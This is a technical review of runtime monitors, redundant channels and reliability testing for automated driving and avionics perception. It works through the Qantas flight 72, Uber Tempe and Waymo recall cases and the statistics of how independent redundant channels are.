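If an error comes from a scene unlike the training data, a monitor may be able to detect that the scene is unusual without having the correct output. One common method uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct pictures. It works well on pictures like those in its training data, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the picture is unfamiliar. This check could suit lasting errors because an unusual scene stays unusual as long as it is in view.

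When a person lay down in the road in front of the Volkswagen, the second monitor in *Connected Dependability Cage* flagged the unusual posture and the car made an emergency stop. The developers then retrained the perception network on the recorded scene. On the next attempt, the network recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. Repeating the same scene is an easy test of retraining, and the developers do not report how the network handled people lying in other positions or places.

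Checking for unfamiliar inputs is an imperfect way to detect errors. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a network may handle an unfamiliar picture correctly and fail on an ordinary one. They cite an earlier comparison in which most such checks produced many false alarms and missed many errors when measured against the network's actual mistakes. Two networks trained on the same pictures may also learn different features, so an autoencoder can reconstruct a scene well even though the detector fails on it.

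The size of the input space makes the task harder. Cima and colleagues note that a 512 by 512 pixel colour picture consists of 786,432 numbers, and that nobody can exactly describe the small part of that space occupied by pictures a camera could take. Engineers can check simpler properties, such as brightness or contrast, but a picture can easily pass these checks for the wrong reasons. If software brightens a dark picture before the check, the picture passes even though it still lacks the detail that the camera failed to record.

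### How many errors recent monitors detect

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor to recognise, from a lidar detector's internal values, frames in which the detector had missed an object up to 50 metres ahead. Of the 6,019 test frames from recordings of real driving, 918 contained a miss. A designer can choose the monitor's sensitivity, and the table shows the results for four settings. The last column follows from the numbers of frames with and without a miss.

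| Frames with a miss that raise an alarm | Good frames that raise an alarm | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 73% |
| 80% | 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 64% | 80% |
| 95% | 76% | 82% |

Random alarms would be false 85% of the time, so at high sensitivity the monitor does little better than chance. Even at the lowest setting in the table, it would raise a false alarm about every two seconds on recordings with two labelled frames a second. Yatbaz and colleagues intend the monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, and they do not propose relying on it alone.

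Using several frames helped only slightly. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the monitor gave a higher alarm score to the one with the miss 68.6% of the time when it used single frames, and 70.4% when it used four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. The detector's own confidence picked out the frame with the miss only 43.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, at least one of which the detector reports with high confidence.

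A monitor that misses the first wrong frame of a lasting error will probably miss the next one too, because its inputs change as slowly as the detector's. If it instead detected a random half of the wrong frames, it would detect 97% of errors that last five frames. Yatbaz and colleagues measured coverage per frame but not coverage per error, which is a different quantity.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors that check whether a driving model's planned path matches the model's written explanation of it. On 100 plans, 9 of them unsafe, versions that described the path only relative to the car flagged 5 or 6 of the unsafe plans and raised 28 to 44 false alarms on the 91 safe ones. Versions that took the lanes into account did better, but still raised 18 to 38 false alarms. Nine unsafe plans are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. A plan can also match its explanation and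 still be dangerous if neither accounts for a pedestrian.

Even a perfect detector of perception errors would raise many unnecessary alarms, because most of the errors Kaul and colleagues studied fell below their thresholds for a critical event. A monitor that predicts collisions avoids this problem. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) trained such a monitor on simulated driving, then searched for situations in which it was wrong so they could retrain it on those situations. With false alarms on 5% of safe frames, their monitor raised the share of dangerous frames detected by up to 37.8 percentage points.

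The median warning came 2.8 to 4.2 seconds before the crash. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 2.4 seconds to react and stop on a dry road, so most of these warnings would come in time. But the monitor depends on its training data, so it may not warn of a crash unlike any in the simulations.

### What the system does after an alarm

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds. Hanselaar and colleagues gave one channel a false detection of a pedestrian in the car's lane and compared several designs. A simple design that always brakes hard when its monitor raises an alarm braked at 8 m/s² and never completed the journey. The Safety Shell could switch to another channel's path or keep the current one, so it completed every journey, and its peak braking averaged 0.2 m/s².

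The Safety Shell also waits before it responds to a real error. In one run, the first channel placed a pedestrian safely away from the road, while the second showed the pedestrian about to cross. The arbiter calculated that the car could continue for another 1.6 seconds before it would need an emergency manoeuvre. It was set to switch to the second channel only once this time had fallen to 1.5 seconds, so it waited one more cycle. The error was still there, so the arbiter switched, and the car continued safely without emergency braking.

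If no other channel can continue the journey, the system can slow down or stop. In the earlier example of an obstacle that comes into view 80 metres away on a dry road, slowing from 60 to 30 km/h raises the tolerance time from 3.5 to 8.8 seconds. Ferreira and colleagues warn that handing control to a human driver is riskier when the situation calls for a fast reaction.

A system can also try to repair the output. Software can remove haze or raindrops from a picture, a backup sensor can replace a broken one, and a network that cannot tell a car from a truck can report a "vehicle". Such repairs work only if the system has identified the cause and the missing information is available. They do not help with an object outside the network's categories.

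An alarm stops the system from acting on a wrong output, but it does not make the channel work again. If the car ignores its camera channel until an unrecognised truck is out of view, the lidar channel has no backup for as long as it would if the error had gone undetected. However, the alarm lets the car respond to the lost backup by stopping. If stopping takes 10 seconds after each alarm, then in the example with 99% coverage and errors that last an hour, the car drives without a backup for about 47 seconds per error on average, compared with 37 seconds if detection immediately restored the channel.

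### When a reset fails

A reset can delete a non-existent car from a tracker's memory or reload a damaged network weight, but it does not end an error caused by the scene.

Suppose a truck that a detector can't recognise stays in view for a minute. The system's checks detect the error after one second, and a restart takes two seconds. The detector then misses the truck again, so the cycle runs 20 times. An error log would show 20 errors of one second each, although the channel never reported the truck. An engineer who used these durations in the overlap formula would underestimate the risk of a combined failure. If each restart also clears the tracker, the car repeatedly loses its speed estimates for all other traffic.

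Stopping the car may not end the error, for the same reason. If the car stops in front of the truck, its camera image hardly changes, so the channels keep disagreeing. Hanselaar and colleagues acknowledge that their car could get stuck when no available path passes every channel's check. They suggest the arbiter could give less weight to an object that only one channel reports, or a remote operator could look at the scene once the car has stopped, but they leave both ideas to future work. *Connected Dependability Cage* includes a control centre from which an operator can change the driving mode, steer the car remotely or send someone to help.

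The system also needs to keep track of repeated failures in each channel. In the Safety Shell, the arbiter counts how often each channel's plans have recently been unsafe and lowers its preference for that channel accordingly, so a channel that recovers briefly and then fails again would gradually lose priority. Hanselaar and colleagues switched this feature off in their tests because the runs were too short for it to matter, so they have not shown how well it works. *Connected Dependability Cage* also describes a planned switch to a fallback without learned components, which had not yet been tested.

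### Is a good monitor as hard to build as the system it checks?

Some engineers hope that a well-tested monitor can make an unproven component acceptable. ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for drones, describes a monitor that can switch from a complex control function to a recovery function. Under this design, only the monitor, the switch and the recovery function need a high level of assurance. EASA does not recognise the standard as a means of complying with its rules, and Cima and colleagues set out several objections to it in *CoDANN II*.

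Cima and colleagues mainly object that recognising danger can be as difficult as the original task. A monitor for an aircraft's landing system would have to notice another aircraft on the runway, which requires much the same perception as the landing system. Proving that the monitor is reliable is then at least as hard as proving that the landing system is. In that case, they argue, engineers can probably build a more reliable system by putting the extra complexity into the main system instead.

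Cima and colleagues also doubt that a simple recovery is always available. An aircraft that stops while taxiing may be standing on a runway that another aircraft is about to use. Switching between the two functions can itself cause unexpected behaviour, and they cite Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as disasters in which arrangements of this kind failed. Even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, not make them less frequent, and an aircraft that has to abandon every second landing is of little use.

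A monitor can be simple because it doesn't have to do the whole task. The lidar check by Buerkle and colleagues can detect that something occupies the road without deciding whether it is a pedestrian or a pram. Each of their two checks took less than 20 milliseconds on a type of low-power processor that can meet the car industry's safety requirements. Engineers can also analyse a grid of squares and a few physical limits far more thoroughly than they can analyse a neural network. Buerkle and colleagues accept that a monitor simpler than the main channel can detect only some of the main channel's errors.

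Cima and colleagues agree that a monitor can work where the task allows it. Their example is a taxiing aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway. The monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far, or if a conventional image-processing program finds the line in a different place than the network does. Ferreira and colleagues report that, in simulated tests, the monitoring system kept the aircraft on the runway every time the network would have steered it off.

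The choice therefore depends on the kind of error. Simple checks work fairly well for errors about where things are, including lasting ones, because a sensor can measure position directly. They do not help when a detector classifies a pedestrian as a statue or a red light as green. To catch those errors, a monitor must interpret the scene to some degree, and the many false alarms in *TRIM* and *Drive the Thoughts* suggest that this is as difficult as Cima and colleagues claim.

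Their advice to improve the main channel instead is less convincing. Suppose the main channel is wrong in 1% of encounters. Halving its error rate would leave errors in 0.5%, while adding a monitor with 90% coverage would leave undetected errors in only 0.1%. Even a mediocre monitor can therefore help more than a large improvement to the channel, provided that the car can respond safely and false alarms are rare enough. But to rely on the 90% figure, engineers have to show that it holds for the channel's rare and lasting errors, which requires many examples of the errors that are hardest to find.

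Cima and colleagues include in their own design a check for unfamiliar inputs, which they regard as a monitor in its own right. They also limit the neural network to single pictures and leave everything that depends on time to conventional tracking software. They require a high level of assurance for all of these parts together, and they do not lower it even when another monitor is present. They leave to future work whether a monitor could ever justify a lower requirement for the network.

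## What do accident investigations and field records show?

Accident investigators often find that part of the system was working correctly and could have prevented the harm. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, more than 100 people were injured even though two of the three sensor units gave correct readings throughout. The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, but the company testing the car had switched it off.

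### Qantas flight 72

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) reconstructs an accident on 7 October 2008 involving an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. The aircraft had no learned components, but the accident shows how a series of short errors can defeat logic that handles single errors and permanent errors well.

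Three units supplied the flight-control computers with the aircraft's airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings. If this angle becomes too large, the aircraft can stall, so the computers lower the nose. At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began sending brief wrong values, or spikes, among its data, and it marked the false angles as valid. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected, and the crew began to receive stall and overspeed warnings, most of them false.

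The computers read the three angles 25 times a second and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of these two values differed too much from the median of all three, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds, so a single spike had no effect. If any unit's value stayed too far from the median for more than a second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

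The flaw was in how the computers returned to normal operation after the 1.2 seconds. They accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 without comparing them with unit 3, so a second spike from unit 1 at that moment went straight into the average. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with readings of 50.6 degrees from unit 1 and 2.3 degrees from unit 2. The computers averaged these to about 26 degrees and lowered the nose as if the aircraft were about to stall.

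The first dive began at 12:42:27, and for about 1.8 seconds the captain's control inputs had no effect. The dive threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker dive followed at 12:45:08.

The error lasted between 0.4 seconds and one second if one counts only the spike that caused the first dive, but the unit's faulty behaviour would have continued until someone switched it off. The rule for rejecting a unit timed each spike separately, starting from zero. A rule that counted spikes over a one-minute period would probably have rejected unit 1 before the first dive.

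For most other measurements, the computers used the median of the three units, which a single wrong unit can't shift far. The designers had a good reason to treat the angle of attack differently, because its second and third sensors sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong too. The method the designers chose to guard against this common-cause failure let one faulty unit influence the result.

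The redundant computers did not help much either. Each of the three primary computers had two channels that checked each other. Separate teams had programmed the channels, but from the same specification, so both channels followed the flawed rule. They read the data at slightly different moments, which eventually made them disagree and caused the first computer to hand over control. The computer in control a few minutes later used the same rule and commanded the second dive.

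A330s and the closely related A340s had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only known accident of its kind. That rate, about 3.6 per 100 million flight hours, was acceptable under the certification guidance for a failure of this severity, even though one unit's wrong data could make the aircraft dive. Airbus later redesigned the calculation so that no single unit's wrong data can affect it (ATSB, 2011).

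### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was travelling at about 72 km/h. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains a detailed record of what the software calculated.

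| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
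| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until it happened. But every time the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving sideways. The design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

No classification lasted much longer than a second, so a test that timed each one would have recorded a series of short errors. But the car acted on the predicted path, which was wrong for 4.4 seconds. Much the same failure occurred in the simulated car described earlier, whose tracker kept treating a pedestrian as a new object.

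The error lasted 4.4 seconds, longer than the tolerance time of slightly more than three seconds, after which the car could no longer stop before reaching the woman. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It first detected her when she was about 107 metres away.

The car had cameras, radar and lidar, but the software merged their data into one picture. The radar estimated the woman's speed when it first detected her. When the lidar classified her differently 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with unknown speed. It lost the radar's correct estimate because the sensors were not separate channels.

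The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before responding. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late to do so, and the car sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 28 km/h instead of 63 km/h.

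Volvo's own emergency braking was a second channel that Uber could have used. Uber and Volvo set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. In 17 of them, its system prevented the collision by slowing the car enough for her to get out of the way. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h.

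The last protection was the operator, who was supposed to watch the road with her hands close to the steering wheel. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds before the impact until one second before it. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one in autumn 2017. A camera recorded the operators, but Uber seldom checked the recordings, so an operator's inattention could go undetected as a latent failure.

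The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was testing at no more than 40 km/h at the time.

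### Two cars and one towed pickup

In a fleet, the same software drives every car, so an error in one car can recur in the others. This happened with two of Waymo's driverless taxis in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

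Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup while it was being towed. Both collisions were minor and nobody was hurt. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo explained that the cars had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because it stayed at an angle to the tow truck. The cars must have detected the pickup to predict its movement, so a better view of it would not necessarily have helped.

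For each car, the error ended when the encounter did, but it persisted in the fleet until Waymo had updated every car. Waymo's recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), covers 444 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. Waymo began installing the correction nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024.

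A larger fleet also encounters rare scenes more often. If one car would meet a particular scene once in ten years, a fleet of 444 cars would meet it about every eight days, and a fleet of 4,488, the number Waymo recalled in November 2026, would meet it more than once a day. If the software always fails in that scene, the failures happen just as often. The company also has more chances to notice the problem, and one update can correct every car.

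### School buses and the limits of a correction

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and remain stopped. In September 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for such buses began driving on too early. Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that kept the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car drove on.

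A change to the predictions exposed a weakness in the older feature, which had not previously caused Waymo's cars to pass school buses illegally. All 3,067 affected cars then had this problem. Waymo knew of 12 citations from the authorities but no collisions. It updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, and that it declined a request to suspend service in school districts.

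The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. These details are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

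The result was the same as in the autumn, but this time a human had supplied the wrong information. The car was already in a safe position, and waiting longer would have done little harm. In such cases, a system can reasonably require two separate confirmations before it moves, although it will then sometimes block traffic unnecessarily.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another case on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

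Human drivers make this mistake too. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's school district has reported thousands of such violations in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers. In the January case, five other vehicles passed the same bus. These totals don't show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers are more likely to pass a stopped school bus, because they don't include how often each group meets one.

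### Closed lanes, floods and hidden police officers

In spring 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones on freeways. According to Waymo's recall report, this happened once in the Phoenix area on 11 April, five times on 19 April, and seven times in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May (cited in The Washington Times, 2026). If the cars had made independent mistakes, 12 of the 13 entries would be very unlikely to fall on just two days, so the cars on each day probably met similar scenes.

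Waymo gave two possible causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. InsideEVs reported in *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* that the cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking the closure. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May incidents, began installing new software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

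The problems continued, and in November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways because of a series of construction-zone incidents. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo had filed another recall for closed lanes and was still working on a fix. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

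Waymo filed a second recall at the same time, after a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the problem as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the car set off because it could no longer see the officer, a short gap in perception caused it to drop an instruction that was still in force.

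In April 2026, an empty Waymo car showed a different weakness, in decision-making rather than perception. On a flooded road, it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

| Error | First known event | Waymo updated or restricted the fleet | Vehicles |
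|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | By 12 January 2024 | 444 |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | By 17 November 2025 | 3,067 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 11 April 2026 | From 19 May 2026 | 3,871 |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | On 20 April 2026 | 3,791 |

Although new software took weeks to reach every car, Waymo restricted driving near likely floods the same day the incident happened. Such a restriction can be applied before anyone understands the cause of an error, and it shortens the time in which the fleet can repeat it.

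The cars had detected the pickup, the school buses and the water. Extra sensors would have added little protection, because the mistake came later, when the software predicted what would happen or decided what to do. This fits the model by Popov and colleagues, in which failures of the driving policy caused more accidents than failures of perception. But an error that a second sensor corrected would rarely lead to a recall, so perception errors may be much more common than these recalls suggest.

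Stopping at a dark traffic light may be reasonable for a single car, but it becomes a hazard when dozens of cars do it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars blocked streets by stopping at traffic lights that had gone dark, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. They held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

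### What crash rates show about redundancy

Despite these failures, Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human-driven cars, according to Head Topics. A fair comparison has to measure crashes over the same distance, on similar roads and in similar conditions, because crash rates differ greatly between, for example, city streets and freeways.

A crash rate measures the combined effect of everything that keeps the cars safe, including redundant channels, the quality of the main channel, remote assistants, and decisions about where and when to drive. If Waymo keeps its cars off flooded roads, its crash rate may fall even though its software handles floods no better than before.

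A fleet's crash rate can't show how much redundancy contributes to its safety. Suppose fleet A has two channels that each fail in 1% of dangerous encounters, independently of each other, so both fail in 0.01%. Fleet B has one channel that fails in 0.01% of dangerous encounters and a second that always fails at the same time as the first. The two fleets have the same crash rate, but the second channel prevents 99% of the crashes that would occur with only the first channel in fleet A, and none in fleet B.

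The difference matters when conditions change. If both companies expand to a snowy city where every channel fails ten times as often, fleet A's two channels fail together in 1% of dangerous encounters, 100 times as often as before. Fleet B's joint failure rate rises only tenfold, to 0.1%. The companies could not have predicted this from their earlier crash rates.

Crash rates also omit errors that happened to do no harm. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus error or the closed freeway lanes, so neither affected its record of serious crashes. But in one Austin case, a car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

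A crash does not prove that a channel failed. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations and have to establish whether the car reacted late or the child came into view too late for any car to stop.

A long driving record also provides little information about an error that arrives with a new release. Waymo had been driving for years when the school-bus error first appeared, about a month after the release date, so an average over those years mostly describes older software. Crashes caused by the same flaw, such as the two collisions with the towed pickup, provide less information than the same number of unrelated crashes.

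A crash count can fail to reveal a serious software fault. Uber's record before the Tempe accident did not show that its software discarded an object's past movements whenever it reclassified the object. The test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and March 2018, they had 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle struck the test car.

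To judge redundancy, engineers need records of the errors that another channel corrected, including how long each error lasted, but companies seldom publish them. The ATSB investigation is an exception. It found that the same unit on the same A330 had the same fault in September 2006, when it produced false stall warnings for about 30 minutes with no reported effect on the aircraft's path. The fault disappears when someone switches the unit off and on again, and the unit was in use on that aircraft two years later. The ATSB thought the designers would probably have examined repeated spikes more closely if they had known that a unit could produce them. A thorough investigation of the 2006 flight could have given Airbus that information before the accident.

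## How can anyone show that the risk is low enough?

Manufacturers can't show by driving alone that a vehicle fails less than once in a billion hours, because the test would take longer than the vehicle lasts. Engineers therefore test each channel separately, which takes far less driving, and calculate how often the channels would fail together. That calculation depends on how often the channels share an error and how long their errors last, both of which are hard to measure.

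### How long a failure-free test has to be

Suppose a vehicle fails at a constant rate of λ an hour. The probability that it drives T hours without a failure is exp(−λT). If the vehicle completes a test that it would have had only a 5% chance of completing at rate λ, the test supports a rate below λ with 95% confidence. More generally, for confidence 1 − α, the vehicle has to drive

T = −ln(α)/λ

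hours without a failure. At 95% confidence, −ln(α) is about 3.

| Failure rate to support | Failure-free hours | Years of non-stop driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ an hour | 30,000 | 3.4 |
| 10⁻⁷ an hour | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 10⁻⁹ an hour | 3 billion | 340,000 |

Testing with a fleet is faster than testing with one car, but it would still take too long. If the 4,488 cars that Waymo recalled in November 2026 drove day and night, they would need 76 years to complete 3 billion hours. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

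The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, but a new release can bring new errors, as it did with Waymo's cars and school buses. If a company released new software every month, the same 4,488 cars could drive at most 3.3 million hours with each version. That would support a rate of about one failure in a million hours, which is a thousand times the target rate.

### Testing each channel alone

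In 2020, Mobileye described separate testing as a main advantage of its two subsystems, which had their own fleets of test cars. The company expected to validate each subsystem with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. Supporting a claim that a subsystem fails at most once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure. If the two subsystems failed independently, they would very rarely fail at the same time.

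How rare the errors must be depends on how long they last, because the rate of combined failures is λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂). The table is calculated from a target of 10⁻⁹ combined failures an hour for two equal, independent channels, treating every overlap as dangerous. The conclusion holds only if both tests are right, so each needs 97.5% confidence, which makes the test length slightly more than 3/λ.

| Average error duration | Each channel may fail once in | Failure-free test of each channel |
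|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 750 hours | 2,800 hours |
| 1 minute | 5,800 hours | 21,000 hours |
| 1 hour | 45,000 hours | 165,000 hours |
| 8 hours | 126,000 hours | 467,000 hours |

Even the test in the last row is thousands of times shorter than a direct test. But testers have to know how long errors last to choose the right row, and a failure-free test contains no errors to measure. They would have to estimate the duration from another source, such as minor errors, simulations or earlier software. If they assume errors last one second and they actually last an hour, combined failures will be 3,600 times as frequent as calculated.

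### How independent do the channels have to be?

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) examines the other assumption, that the channels fail independently. It starts from German traffic in 2019, when about one person died for every 250 million kilometres driven. In its most favourable case, an automated car must be ten times safer than that, and perception errors may account for half of its remaining fatal accidents. This allows one fatal perception error in 5 billion kilometres.

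To measure perception directly, testers need pictures in which people have marked the correct answers. Successive pictures are nearly alike, so Gottschalk and colleagues counted only one for every 10 metres of driving. The table gives the number of pictures needed at 95% confidence and the cost of labelling them at about 0.78 euros each, the study's lowest estimate.

| What the testers assume | Labelled pictures | Cost of labels |
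|---|---|---|
| Nothing; they test the whole system | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Two networks with an error correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |
| Two independent networks | 52 million | €40 million |

The direct test would cost about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. With two independent networks, each must fail no more than once in about 70,000 kilometres, and a large company could easily afford to test for that.

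These figures also depend on an unstated assumption about how long errors last. Gottschalk and colleagues multiplied the two networks' failure probabilities per kilometre, which counts the networks as failing together whenever both fail somewhere in the same kilometre. Multiplying per picture instead would have required only 5.2 million pictures by the same method. Using kilometres is more cautious for errors that last a few seconds, but not for dirt that stays on a lens all day.

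The correlation in the middle row is 0 if the networks' errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. If each network fails with a small probability p and the correlation is ρ, both fail with probability

ρp + p²

For rare errors, ρ is roughly the fraction of one network's failures that the other network shares. Here p is about 0.000014 per kilometre, so even if that fraction is only 1%, the first term is 700 times as large as the second. The correlation would have to be about as small as p to get most of the benefit of independence.

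The correlations that Gottschalk and colleagues measured were far higher. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and to classify small photographs of animals and machines. When both networks in a pair learned from the same pictures, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.74. Changing the structure of one network or its starting weights made almost no difference. Training the networks on separate pictures lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. So when one network was wrong about a letter, the other was also wrong about 62% of the time, compared with 74% when they shared training data.

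The researchers also tried adding a penalty during training when one network repeated the other's mistakes. A mild penalty lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and slightly improved the pair's combined accuracy. A severe penalty lowered it below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%, so the networks differed mainly because they had become less accurate.

Giving the networks different views helped most. When five networks each saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. Cameras and lidars differ by much more than a viewing angle, so real channels may be less correlated. The tasks were also easy academic ones with high error rates, so the results don't show how often two good detectors would miss the same truck. However, Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that even with the lowest correlation they observed, 0.15,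 the test would be at most ten times shorter.

A manufacturer that tried to show that the correlation between its own channels is low enough would have to drive as far as if it tested the whole system directly. In the best case above, the second network must share no more than about one in 70,000 of the first network's failures. To show this, the testers would have to observe about 210,000 failures of the first network without the second failing once. The first network fails only once in 70,000 kilometres, so this would take about 15 billion kilometres. Making the first network more reliable doesn't help, because its failures then take longer to collect.

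Testers can collect failures faster by seeking out fog, night driving and unusual vehicles. But they then need to know how often such conditions occur in normal driving, and they may overlook the condition that makes both channels fail. Evidence of independence therefore has to come partly from understanding why each channel fails, as well as from counting failures.

### Lasting errors make test data less informative

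The formula for test length assumes that each hour or picture is a fresh trial. In the running example, the camera channel misses an obstacle on 1% of its outputs, and a miss follows a miss with probability 0.95. The correlation r between one output and the next is then 0.949. Over a long recording, this makes the variance of the measured error rate larger by a factor of

(1 + r)/(1 − r) ≈ 39

An hour of recording contains 72,000 outputs but gives only as much information about the miss rate as 1,900 independent ones. If the measured miss rate is 1%, testers who treat the outputs as independent will report a margin of error of 0.07 percentage points, when the correct margin is 0.45 points.

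Clustered misses lengthen a test less when the channel never fails during it. To support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, testers need 299 outputs in a row without a miss if misses are independent, which takes 15 seconds. If misses are clustered, they need about 5,900, which takes five minutes. The test is 20 times as long because misses arrive in runs of 20 on average, so runs begin a twentieth as often as independent misses would occur.

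Testers can remove most of the problem by using fewer pictures. In this example, outputs three seconds apart have a correlation of less than 0.05, so the testers can keep one picture every three seconds and treat those pictures as nearly independent. The pictures in between added almost no information. But this method fails if some errors last much longer than the average suggests. A detector that misses a particular van throughout an encounter will still miss it three seconds later, so the testers should count encounters instead of pictures. If fog causes the errors, they should count foggy days.

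A short recording usually makes a channel with clustered misses look better than it is, but a recording that happens to contain a long run of misses makes the channel look far worse than it is.

### When a clean test lowers confidence

In practice, testers don't know how strongly their results are correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents a method for this situation that uses the two-state chain but treats both the failure probability and the persistence as unknown.

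In this Bayesian method, an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as results come in. Assessors can rarely justify prior beliefs about every possible failure probability, so Salako and Zhao ask for only a few, such as how confident the assessor is that the software has met its engineering goal and that its tests are positively correlated. The method then finds the most pessimistic set of prior beliefs that fits these statements and calculates how much confidence those beliefs support after testing.

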